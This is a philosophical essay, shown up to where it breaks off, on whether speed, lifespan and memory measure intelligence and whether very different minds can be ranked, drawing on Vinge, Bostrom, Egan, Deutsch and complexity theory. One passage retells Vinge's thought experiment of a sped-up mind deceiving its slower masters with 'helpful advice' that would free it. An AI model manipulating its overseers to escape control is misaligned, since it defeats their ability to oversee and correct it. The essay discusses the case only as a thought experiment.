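# Speed, Lifespan and Memory as Measures of Intelligence, and Whether Very Different Minds Can Be Ranked

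## What is being compared: speed, lifespan, memory and intelligence

One mind can exceed another in speed, lifespan or memory. People differ only modestly in these respects. One person might finish a sum in half the time another needs, live thirty years longer, or remember names that everybody else has forgotten. Philosophers and computer scientists also consider artificial and imaginary minds that think thousands of times faster than a person, or millions of times slower. Such minds raise the questions of whether a mind is more intelligent merely because it thinks faster, lives longer or remembers more, and whether any single ranking by intelligence can include them all.

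### Two separate questions

Deciding whether speed, lifespan and memory are measures of intelligence does not settle whether very different minds can be ranked, or vice versa. For example, someone can hold that a sped-up version of a chess player, identical except for speed, is more intelligent than the original, and still deny that anybody could rank the chess player against an octopus, which has different senses, a different body and different goals.

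The reverse combination is just as coherent, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adopts it in *The Singularity*. To examine the argument that machines more intelligent than people would build even more intelligent ones, he assumes that every system has an intelligence value, so any two systems can be compared. He separately assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that only speeds up does not become more intelligent. One of his examples is a machine twice as fast as its maker and 10% more intelligent, which makes sense only if speed and intelligence are separate quantities. Chalmers does not argue for either assumption at that point, and he grants that someone might deny that intelligence is a single measurable property.

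Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the "linear model", the view that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) contrasts realists, who think intelligence is one capacity measurable in all systems, with pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common measure. The dispute matters little when all the subjects are human. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that psychologists can write one test for children and another for adults, but this approach fails for entities that differ profoundly in speed, senses and surroundings.

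### Speed, subjective time and quality of thought

*Speed* is the number of steps of thought a mind completes per unit of clock time. If two people add up the same restaurant bill by the same method, and one takes ten seconds and the other takes twenty, the first is twice as fast.

*Subjective time* is time counted in a mind's own steps of thought instead of by the clock. Chess players similarly measure a game's length in moves, so a forty-move game is equally long whether it took ten minutes or a year by post. The word "subjective" can mislead because it also suggests how long a period feels. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that a minute sometimes feels much longer than a minute and sometimes much shorter. That feeling can change without any change in the rate of thought, as when a dull lecture seems endless to a listener who is thinking at the usual speed.

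*Quality of thought* is what a mind can work out in a given number of steps with a given memory. For example, two people might find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One adds the numbers in order, which takes 99 additions. The other notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are fifty such pairs, and so reaches 5,050 in a few steps. Even if both calculate at the same pace, the second person finishes far sooner, so timing alone cannot separate speed from quality.

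The distinction between speed and quality is familiar from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book's third chapter, says that a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. The guide notes that a baker can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. By analogy, it counts a system that does the same intelligent things faster as more intelligent, which Chalmers's assumption rules out. Both treat speed and quality as distinct, but they differ on whether the word "intelligence" covers speed.

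### Working memory and long-term memory

*Working memory* is what a mind can hold and manipulate at once, such as the digits of a telephone number between hearing it and dialling it. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, reports that psychologists once put its capacity in people at about seven items and have since revised the figure to four, give or take one. Without rehearsal, the contents fade within about 15 to 20 seconds. An item is a chunk, meaning whatever a person can treat as one unit. Someone who recognises 1945 as a year can hold it as one item instead of four separate digits.

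*Long-term memory* is what a mind has stored and can later retrieve, such as the name of a childhood street or how to ride a bicycle. Finley describes its capacity in people as essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can take in during a lifetime. Someone who knows ten thousand facts about a murder case may still be able to consider only four of them at once, which is why Finley calls working memory the major bottleneck of human cognition.

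### Five imagined minds

Speed, lifespan, memory and intelligence are easier to compare using minds that each differ from a person in one known respect. The first of the five minds used here is an ordinary human who lives 80 years. The other four begin as exact copies of that human, with the same knowledge, habits and methods, except for one change to each. How they might be built doesn't matter here.

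| Mind | Speed, compared with the human | Life by the clock | Life in subjective time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 1 | 80 years | 80 years | about 4 items at once; ordinary forgetting |
| Fast copy | 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years | as the human |
| Slow copy | 1/1,000,000 | 80 million years | 80 years | as the human |
| Long-lived copy | 1 | 100,000 years | 100,000 years | as the human |
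| Large-memory copy | 1 | 80 years | 80 years | 1,000 items at once; forgets nothing |

The *fast copy* takes 1,000 steps of thought while the human takes one. One second on the clock gives it 1,000 seconds of subjective time, or about 17 minutes. If a human takes five seconds to say a sentence, the copy has 83 minutes to think about it before it ends. Its 80 subjective years take 0.08 of a calendar year (80 ÷ 1,000), or 29 days.

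The *slow copy* takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to do one second's worth of human thinking, and 80 million years to do an 80-year lifetime's worth. If a human asked it a question at birth and died at eighty, it would have had about 42 minutes of subjective time to consider the answer. Finley dates the invention of writing to about 5,000 years ago, so all of written history would last less than two days of the slow copy's subjective time.

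The *long-lived copy* thinks at the ordinary pace, has an ordinary human memory, and lives for 100,000 years, the length of 1,250 ordinary lives. Nobody knows what its memory would hold after that long, because the evidence that human long-term memory never fills up comes from people who lived about a century at most.

The *large-memory copy* has an ordinary speed and lifespan, but it holds 1,000 items in mind where the human holds about four. The difference is effectively more than 250-fold, because thinking often consists of relating items to one another, and four items form 6 pairs while 1,000 form 499,500. The copy can consider any of these pairs, but at an ordinary speed of, say, one pair per second, it would need almost six days to go through them all.

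For the fast and slow copies, the conversion between clock time and subjective time is exact, because each step that either copy takes matches a step of the human's. There is no such match between an octopus and a person. Before anyone could say that an octopus thinks at half a person's speed, they would have to identify steps of thought that both kinds of brain share. Claims about relative speed are therefore reliable for copies of one mind, and become less reliable as the minds grow less alike.

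### Why speed and lifespan need separate figures

How much thinking a mind does in its whole life depends on speed and lifespan together:

total subjective time = relative speed × lifespan by the clock

For the ordinary human this gives 1 × 80 = 80 years, for the fast copy 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 years, and for the slow copy 0.000001 × 80,000,000 = 80 years. All three minds do the same amount of thinking. Speed and lifespan can offset each other, so neither figure alone shows how much thinking a mind has done. Someone who hears only that a mind has lived for 80 million years will probably imagine vast accumulated wisdom, and someone who hears only that a mind runs 1,000 times faster than a person may imagine the same.

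The product of speed and lifespan on its own also hides their separate effects. Speed determines how much a mind can think between two outside events, while lifespan determines how many outside events it can witness. If the fast copy had a clock lifespan of 100 years instead of 29 days, its total would rise to 100,000 subjective years, the same as the long-lived copy's. Given a problem with a one-hour deadline, the fast copy would have 1,000 subjective hours to work on it, or nearly six weeks, while the long-lived copy would have one. But the long-lived copy would be better able to find out how a forest changes over ten thousand years, because the fast copy would die after the first hundred and could not make up for the missing observations by thinking more.

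### Profiles, rankings and dominance

A *cognitive profile* is a mind's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. A colleague who writes well and remembers faces but often gets lost has an uneven one. Whether minds can be ranked by their profiles depends on the kind of ranking. In a *total order*, any two items can be compared. Height works this way, since of any two people, one is taller or they are equally tall. A *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked. If jobs are ranked only by pay and commute, a job with better pay and a shorter commute than another ranks higher, but a job with better pay and a longer commute can't be ranked against the other.

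In the first of those cases, minds are ranked by *dominance*. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one, as when a pupil beats a classmate in history and equals them in every other school subject.

Ranking by dominance doesn't require deciding how much each ability counts, but a total score does. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on ten abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total. Four of the ten were speed, working memory, storing new long-term memories and retrieving old ones, so a gain in speed or memory automatically raises the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes different weights for the same abilities, including 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed, and describes them as illustrative. If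 one system had full marks for speed and none for reasoning, and another had the reverse but was otherwise identical, they would tie under the equal weights. Under the unequal weights, the fast system would be eight points behind.

The two real models are easier to rank. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so its total is higher under any positive weights. GPT-4 totals 27% and GPT-5 totals 57% with the equal weights, and about 30% and 64% with the unequal ones.

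A fast copy that lived for 80 years by the clock would dominate the ordinary human on most lists of tasks, since it could wait when waiting was useful. The fast copy that lives for 29 days does not dominate the human if the list includes growing an apple tree from seed. Neither the fast copy nor the large-memory copy dominates the other, because the fast copy is better at meeting deadlines and the large-memory copy is better at problems with hundreds of parts that must be held in mind at once.

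### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Their formal version, universal intelligence, averages an agent's success over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that Chollet's definition differs from its rivals in that he refuses to treat intelligence as a quantity of performance.

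The fast copy shows how the two can differ. Many goals have deadlines, and a mind with 17 minutes to think in each second will meet more of them, so speed seems to add intelligence on the informal wording of Legg and Hutter's definition. But if the human needs fifty rounds to learn to play an unfamiliar card game well, so does the copy, because it uses the same methods. The copy only finishes its own thinking sooner. Chollet's basic measure is based on the number of rounds, not the time they take, though he lists time efficiency as a possible addition for settings where time is short.

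*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) remarks that people more commonly call children gifted for being fast learners than for being walking encyclopedias. But "fast learner" can mean a child who needs little time or one who needs few examples, and a sped-up copy of an average child would be a fast learner only in the first sense.

Legg and Hutter also see a problem with time in their own definition. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on the time scale. An adult who handles a problem at once may be relying on experience. At the other extreme, a mind with unlimited time might solve a hard problem by trying one possibility after another, which takes little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence seems to lie in adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. The word "quickly" has the same two senses here.

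After 50,000 years, the long-lived copy can probably achieve many goals that it couldn't at thirty, but on Chollet's definition the extra skill is no sign of greater efficiency, because the copy has had so much more experience to draw on. The large-memory copy may well be more intelligent on both definitions, since a learner that forgets nothing needs less repetition, and Chollet states that his definition includes memory. He also says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he offers his as a useful one for research. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the fast copy and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than the human it came from.

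## Thought experiments about faster minds, and the argument from universal computation

### Weak and strong superhumanity

People often imagine a mind greater than a human one as a human mind running faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought this leaves out the more important possibility.

Vinge's example of pure speed is a prisoner. You are locked in your house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He has little doubt that over a few years of your time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Ten years of your time would be about five minutes of theirs. He calls a mind like this *weakly superhuman* and guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time.

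*Strong superhumanity* requires a mind that differs from a human one in more than its speed. Vinge finds such a mind hard to describe, so he compares it to a dog's. He asks whether a dog whose mind was sped up enormously would gain any human understanding after living a thousand subjective years, and he plainly expects the answer no. He adds in brackets that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, omits this remark. The remark helps show that the dog is limited by the way its mind works, which extra speed does not change.

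### Twenty poodles running a program

In a 1997 mailing list post, *Genius dogs*, Nick Bostrom asked whether we could turn a human brain into a superintelligence just by speeding it up enough, and whether we could do the same with a dog's brain.

His answer relies on the *Turing machine*, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once its tape holds a description of that machine. Bostrom points out that any person of normal intelligence could do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience. He also accepts Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. If brains and superintelligences are both mechanical in this sense, a sped-up person who ran the right program could be a superintelligence.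 Bostrom guesses that the program might be short enough for her to memorise.

He then describes how to do it with dogs. An experimenter spends a few months training each of twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that it carries out the basic operations of a Turing machine. The experimenter then copies the dogs' brains onto an enormous computer and shows the copies a virtual tape of instructions. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but rarely all at the same moment, so the computer takes the majority's response as the output and gives any dissenting dog a virtual electric shock. If the tape holds a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain, the dogs together will perform feats of genius.

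Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered the same day: "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program." He wrote that it would make no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carried out the operations. This seems right about the poodles, since none of them would learn anything beyond when to push a paw. Speed would affect only how soon the answers came. If simulating one second of a genius's brain took a million billion operations (estimates vary enormously), dogs that managed one operation per second would need about 32 million years.

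The post therefore doesn't conflict with Vinge's example, which is about a dog's brain thinking as a dog, not executing somebody else's program. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, agreed with Vinge that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. But he warned that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

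Bostrom's 2014 book adds a third category, *collective* superintelligence, to the speed and quality superintelligences introduced in the previous section. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective is especially good at tasks its members can split up and do in parallel, and that it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A speed superintelligence would find the outside world very slow, and might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. To illustrate quality superintelligence, the guide compares humans with other animals, and people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it.

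Ten people thinking for an hour take as many steps as one person thinking for ten hours, but the guide argues that a fast individual usually does better than a group. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group also has to spend time communicating. It may have more varied knowledge, but the guide argues that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That depends on whether the mind would think of those approaches, and a fast copy of someone who has never thought of checking a library catalogue could take a very long time to think of it.

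Bostrom says the three forms differ in *direct reach*, meaning the tasks each can do well by itself. He thinks they have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast human who couldn't solve some problem might do thousands of subjective years of research, build a mind of higher quality, and have that mind solve it.

Indirect reach measures what a mind can bring about more than how intelligent it is. A homeowner who can hire an electrician can get a house rewired, but still doesn't know how to do it. The equality also assumes enough time. The fast copy from the previous section lives for only 29 days by the clock, or 80 subjective years, so it can do no more research than one person can in a lifetime. It would finish sooner, but a lifetime's work might not be enough to build anything better than itself.

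### Why a fast dog seems no more intelligent

Indirect reach helps explain why a fast human seems more capable and a fast dog doesn't. Someone who can't follow a book on statistics can go back and learn the algebra first, write down what they have understood, and look for their mistakes. They can use extra time to develop new methods, which help them learn still more methods. Dogs learn too, but nobody has seen a dog progress from fetching sticks to arithmetic by practising for longer, so a dog given a thousand years would probably still do much the same things.

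But some of the contrast comes from how people fill in the story. If the dog's mind runs a thousand times faster and the world around it doesn't, a ball that is in the air for three seconds seems to hang there for 50 minutes, and a ten-minute walk lasts almost a week. Such a dog would have hardly any new experiences per subjective hour, so its failure to learn would be little evidence about its mind. If its surroundings speed up as well, nothing changes from the dog's point of view except that it lives for a thousand years, and the thought experiment becomes one about a long life.

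The fast human also has an unfair advantage, because most people imagine an educated adult with access to books. Few people would expect a child who grew up alone, without language, to work out calculus even in a thousand subjective years. Much of what makes extra time valuable to humans comes from other humans. The comparison still holds, though, because a fast child in a library with a patient teacher would probably learn to read, and a fast dog in the same library would not.

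Thinking faster would still help the dog. If its muscles could keep up, a dog that thought a thousand times faster would almost never miss a ball. Speed helps both dogs and people with anything that has a deadline, but it doesn't obviously let the dog do tasks that it couldn't already do given enough time.

Brent Allsop (1998) objected to Bostrom's claim about dogs. He argued that the atoms and molecules of the early Earth were certainly less intelligent than a dog, yet they eventually produced dogs and people, so a dog could too, given enough time. But evolution altered the organisms over billions of years, while the fast dog keeps the same brain throughout. Allsop's example therefore supports Vinge's bracketed remark about rewiring, but it doesn't show that a fixed mind can make progress by running for longer.

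So the intuition about the dog still supports a narrower claim, that extra steps of thought are of little use to a mind that can't use them to improve its own methods. Vinge also suggests, more broadly, that some possible mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's. The dog example can't establish this, because humans might have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

### The argument from universal computation

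The science-fiction writer Greg Egan believes that humans have crossed such a threshold. In an extract that appeared in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he starts from *Turing completeness*. Once a computer can perform a certain set of basic operations, someone can program it to do any calculation that any other computer can do, even one that is faster, has more memory, or runs several processors at once.

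As an example, Egan says his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so two gigabytes of working data, an ordinary amount for a computer of 2008, would fill about 2,400 of them. The Amiga would process a little of the data, save the result, prompt him for another disk, and carry on, reaching the same answer extremely slowly.

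Egan "suspects" that something broadly similar is true of minds. Other beings might think faster than we do or have more facts available, but they would use the same general-purpose tools. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation would have plenty to tell us, but he thinks we could understand all of it, given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he begins with the brain's hardware, which he says is Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run. People can increase both, and they already use pencil and paper to keep track of more figures than they can remember. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, Deutsch says, we can use the same technology to make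 our own thinking just as fast.

The astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't grasp, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that any special piece of brain that let them do this could only be another computer. It would affect the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, and people could add one to their own brains.

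This leaves software, which for Deutsch includes a person's ideas, skills and habits. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain is capable of it, but who never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through the learning. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further and compares believing in things that only superhumans could explain to believing in the supernatural.

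Deutsch's argument depends on a broader idea of "us" than Egan's does. Egan's human stays the same and uses a notebook, while Deutsch's human may end up with a faster brain, a larger memory and new parts. A person isn't already an alien's equal just because such changes could make them equal. Deutsch says that an ape could run a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, but nobody takes this to mean that apes are already as intelligent as people.

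### Whether universality puts minds on an equal footing

One worry is that universality is too easy to achieve. A reader who commented on *Interview with Greg Egan* argued that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by the same argument they should in theory be able to understand us. Egan has a good answer, which is that neurons alone don't make a system universal. Someone also has to be able to program it to follow any list of instructions, and nobody can do that with an earthworm.

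The poodle example is harder to dismiss. If Bostrom is right that poodles could learn the basic operations in a few months, then poodles with a long enough tape are as universal as people. So unless poodles are on an equal footing with us, universality isn't enough to put us on an equal footing with the aliens.

Egan and Deutsch each add a requirement that would exclude poodles. Egan requires mastery of abstract reasoning, and Deutsch requires the ability to create explanations. These are reasonable places to look for a threshold, but the theory of computation doesn't show that either ability is unlimited, so that claim needs separate support.

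Deutsch tried to supply some when Patel asked him about animals. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest follows an extremely sophisticated, genetically inherited program, whereas people telling each other a scary story about a wolf are doing something no animal can. Patel raised the case of a cat that works out, without having seen another cat do it, that it can open a door by jumping onto the handle. This looks like a limited kind of creativity, and if limited kinds exist, human creativity might be another of them. Deutsch replied that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also let it jump onto a handle. He may be right about cats, but it doesn't follow that human creativity has no limits.

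#### Finite memory and a finite life

A Turing machine has unlimited tape, while people have limited memory, paper and lifespans. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that real computers are limited too and that this rarely matters. His example is the computer he was speaking through, which had a finite memory and would eventually break down, but the conversation came nowhere near those limits.

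That reply is fair for a video call, but not for imitating a much faster mind by hand. A person who carried out one simple operation per second for 80 years without sleeping would complete about 2.5 billion operations, which a computer running at a billion per second completes in two and a half seconds. The fast copy and the slow copy would each complete the same number, because both have 80 years of subjective time. The long-lived copy, with 100,000 years, would complete about 53 minutes of the computer's work.

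A better reply for Egan is that learning what someone knows takes far less work than imitating them. Students learn in months what Einstein needed years to discover. Another reader of the interview makes this point, and expects that a moderately smarter alien could explain everything it knew to someone like Einstein. The same reader doubts that this settles much, because a person with limited time gains little from being able to understand all of the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts given as much time as needed.

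#### Whether the person understands, or the person plus the notebook

Yudkowsky's complaint about the poodles also applies to Egan's notebook. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his example, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write good answers to written questions in Chinese, without understanding a word. Yudkowsky thought Searle and Bostrom had made much the same mistake of looking for the intelligence in whoever carries out the steps. On either view, a human who simulated an alien's brain on paper might write out the alien's thoughts in the notebook without sharing any of them.

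Egan could answer that people use paper to understand almost anything complicated. A mathematician reading a long proof may have forgotten line 3 by line 40, and we still say that she understands the proof. But she can work out line 3 again, explain why the proof needs it, and notice if someone changes it. Searle's person, who only follows rules, can do none of these things. So Egan's answer works only when the notes support the reader's own reasoning. Turing completeness guarantees that we could follow the rules, but to come to grips with what the aliens say, as Egan puts it, we would need to reason about it ourselves.

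Deutsch's upgrades might avoid the problem. If the extra memory became part of how a person thought, there would be no separate notebook to credit with the understanding. But this again raises the question of whether the one who understands is the original person or someone they have become.

#### Computing and explaining

Being able to compute something is different from being able to explain it. A child can get every long division right without knowing why the method works. People also often understand things they have never computed. For example, someone can see why the number of possible chess games is enormous without counting them.

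Deutsch agrees that universality doesn't provide explanations. He tells Pinker, in Walker's dialogue, that a universal machine can run any program but has almost no knowledge built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program. He still defends universality, arguing that an explanation is also something a brain processes, so a brain with suitable software could hold it. This may well be correct, but it leaves open whether a particular mind will ever find the software.

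Software also makes an obvious difference. A reader commenting on the Egan interview compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, that run on the same hardware and so have the same speed and memory. Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, which means it should take about 91% of the points in a match between them. The claim that "minds differ only in speed and memory" is therefore false of minds as they are, but Egan and Deutsch need it to describe what minds could learn to do.

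Harald Striepe, also commenting on the interview, suspects that a mind has to model many things at once to grasp a complex relationship. If so, a notebook read line by line can't replace working memory. People partly get around the limits of working memory by grouping items into chunks, but nobody has shown that every explanation fits into four chunks.

Vinge later moved partway towards the other side. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this, only an intuition. He had also come to think a more modest kind of superhumanity was plausible, in which the self-aware part of the mind is no deeper than a person's but draws on vast amounts of information that it isn't conscious of. Such a mind would seem much like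 a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might follow its conclusions quite easily, even if they had no hope of reaching them first.

#### Events do not wait

Egan himself makes one exception, a large one, for responding to outside events in real time. A chess player who finds the winning move after the clock has run out still loses, and a driver who works out too late how to avoid a collision still crashes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a mind too slow to act on what it works out isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

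Deutsch would reply that we can speed ourselves up, which is true if we have the technology before the deadline. Fast minds also have to wait for events in the outside world. Pinker notes that medical knowledge depends on how quickly people can run trials, and Deutsch agrees that an artificial mind would need to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. For the fast copy, a five-year drug trial would last 5,000 subjective years, more than sixty of its lifetimes. Thinking a thousand times faster is therefore a full advantage on tasks that consist only of thinking, but a much smaller one when most of the time is spent waiting for results.

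### What a thousand-fold speedup buys

Even when a task requires only thinking, how much speed helps depends on the method. The universality argument doesn't account for this, because it concerns only whether a machine would finish, not how many steps it would take.

A puzzle has 60 switches and 60 lamps. Each switch turns some of the lamps on if they are off and off if they are on, and the wiring is visible. All the lamps start off, and the goal is to turn them all on. One method is to try every combination of switches. Each switch is either pressed or left alone, so *n* switches allow 2*ⁿ* combinations, which is about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for 60 switches.

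The other method uses the fact that pressing a switch twice has no effect. A lamp ends up on if an odd number of the switches connected to it have been pressed, which gives one equation per lamp. The solver solves the first equation for one switch, substitutes the result into the other equations, and repeats until only one switch is left. Each of the roughly 60 rounds changes up to 60 equations with up to 60 terms each, so the method takes at most about 60³, or 216,000, steps.

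The table shows how long each method takes for an ordinary human who completes one step per second without a break, and for the fast copy, which is a thousand times faster. Trying one combination counts as one step.

| Method | Steps for 60 switches | Ordinary human | Fast copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36.5 billion years | 36.5 million years |
| Eliminate one switch at a time | 216,000 | 60 hours | 3.6 minutes |

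An ordinary human who knows the second method finishes in two and a half days, while a fast copy that doesn't know it would need millions of years. To match that time by speed alone, the copy would have to be about five trillion times faster than the human.

With larger puzzles, too, speed helps a mind far more if it already has a good method. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. So in the time a human needs to try every combination for 60 switches, a mind a thousand times faster can do the same for only about 70. With the elimination method, the same speedup raises the number from 60 switches to 600, because multiplying *n* by 10 multiplies *n*³ by 1,000.

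A better method can still be slower on small puzzles. With nine switches there are only 512 combinations to try, while elimination takes up to 729 steps, so someone who tested both methods only on small puzzles might prefer the worse one.

The arithmetic also suggests a way to tell speed from quality without looking inside a mind. A single solution time isn't enough, but the way solution times grow with the size of the puzzle gives evidence about the mind's method. If the puzzle grows from 60 switches to 70, the time for trying every combination rises about a thousand-fold, while the time for elimination rises by about 60%. Speeding the mind up by a fixed factor doesn't change this proportional growth.

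Some problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, have no known shortcut. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. No known method always does this in a number of steps that grows like *n*³, or any other fixed power of the number of cities *n*, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. Deutsch concedes to Patel that many such problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. A mind a thousand times faster would face the same difficulty with slightly longer lists of cities. In practice, a good planner settles for a nearly optimal route, and recognising when that is good enough is arguably part of thinking well.

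### The time hierarchy theorem

Even the cleverest method can't always make up for a lack of time, though the lamp puzzle might suggest that it can. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which is roughly that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program could solve with less. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in *n*² steps.

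Let *f*(*n*) be the smaller limit on the number of steps and *g*(*n*) the larger one. For a standard Turing machine with several tapes, and for limits that the machine can work out efficiently, "sufficiently more" means that *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*).

The proof constructs a problem that no program can solve within *f*(*n*) steps. In outline, a program D takes the text of another program as input and runs that program on that same text for up to *f*(*n*) steps. If the program finishes and outputs yes, D outputs no; otherwise, D outputs yes. Suppose some program Q always gave the same answers as D and always finished within *f*(*n*) steps. When D is given the text of Q, Q finishes in time, so D outputs the opposite of what Q outputs. This contradicts the assumption that they always agree, so no such Q exists. D itself takes longer than *f*(*n*) steps because imitating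 another program step by step requires extra bookkeeping, which accounts for the logarithm.

D's problem is artificial, but the theorem also has consequences for more familiar ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that when chess is extended to boards of any size, deciding who wins from a given position is as hard as any problem that takes exponential time. Together with the theorem, this means that no method, known or undiscovered, can solve all such positions in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the board's size.

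This supports the view that time matters to what a mind can do. Some problems can't be solved without a large number of steps, so a mind that can take enough steps will sometimes succeed where a more ingenious mind limited to too few must fail.

It gives much less support to the idea that a faster copy is in a higher class than its original, because the theorem requires an advantage that keeps growing as the problems get larger, and a thousand-fold speedup is constant. The fast copy can handle somewhat larger cases than the human before a given deadline, as it did with the switches, but the difficulty grows in the same way for both.

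The theorem doesn't affect Egan's claim about what is possible in principle, since a universal machine with enough time and memory can solve every problem the theorem concerns. Nor does the theorem apply to a fixed list of questions, however hard, because a program could store the answers and look them up. A mind with a large enough memory could pass any such test quickly without working anything out.

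## Thought experiments and candidate cases of very slow minds

### Lives of 29 days and 80,000 years

In an 1860 lecture to entomologists, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer imagined people exactly like us except for the pace at which they lived. He estimated that a person needs between a tenth and a sixth of a second to become aware of a sensation, which allows six to ten moments of experience per second. He then shortened or lengthened these moments, along with the pulse and the lifespan, so that a full life always held the same number of moments.

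Von Baer imagined people who lived a thousand times faster than we do and were old at 29 days. They could watch a bullet in flight. Someone born at new moon would see the moon grow full, shrink and vanish, and might conclude that all later nights would be dark. Von Baer then sped life up by another factor of a thousand, which shortened it to about 40 minutes. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would notice the sun sinking and the air getting colder, and would warn his grandchildren that the world was about to end.

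People who lived a thousand times slower than us would live for 80,000 years and experience each year as 8¾ hours. Mushrooms would seem to appear fully grown, and the sun would seem to cross the sky in about a minute with a fiery trail behind it. At a millionth of our pace, the pace of the slow copy from the first section, a person would have only 189 moments of experience in a year. Day and night would blur together, and the sun would look like a glowing arc that rose and sank with the seasons. Von Baer doubted that such people would ever discover that their light came from a ball.

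William James retold the story in chapter 15 of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), on the perception of time. He wrote that winters and summers would seem like quarters of an hour to the person who is a thousand times slower, but three months divided by a thousand is about 2.2 hours. Setting aside the enormous lifespans, James thought it would be rash to deny that some animals differ from us in this way. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll later built on von Baer's idea. Magnus (2011), in *Time-plans of the organisms*, explains that Uexküll defined a moment as the length of time in which an animal cannot notice any movement, and that his colleague Gerhard Brecher put it at 1/18 of a second in people for sight, hearing and touch. The slow copy's moment would last about 15 hours.

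Von Baer deliberately gave his imaginary people no new senses or abilities, so their mistakes come from their evidence, not their reasoning. The philosopher who lives for 40 minutes has watched the sun sink all his life, so he sensibly expects it to keep sinking. His false prediction doesn't show that he is less intelligent than we are.

Von Baer also argued that a slow observer sees nature more accurately, because nature has unlimited time and everything that seems permanent to us is really changing. His own example counts against this, because the slowest person in it can't tell day from night. A slow observer sees mountains wear down but misses the sunrise, and a fast observer does the reverse. Records and instruments can help both. Von Baer pointed out that the 29-day people could read about winter in their ancestors' books, and we use time-lapse film to watch plants grow.

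### Dennett's argument that only relative speed matters

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) replied to Searle's argument, described in the previous section, that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett thought it could be, provided the program ran fast enough to deal with the world.

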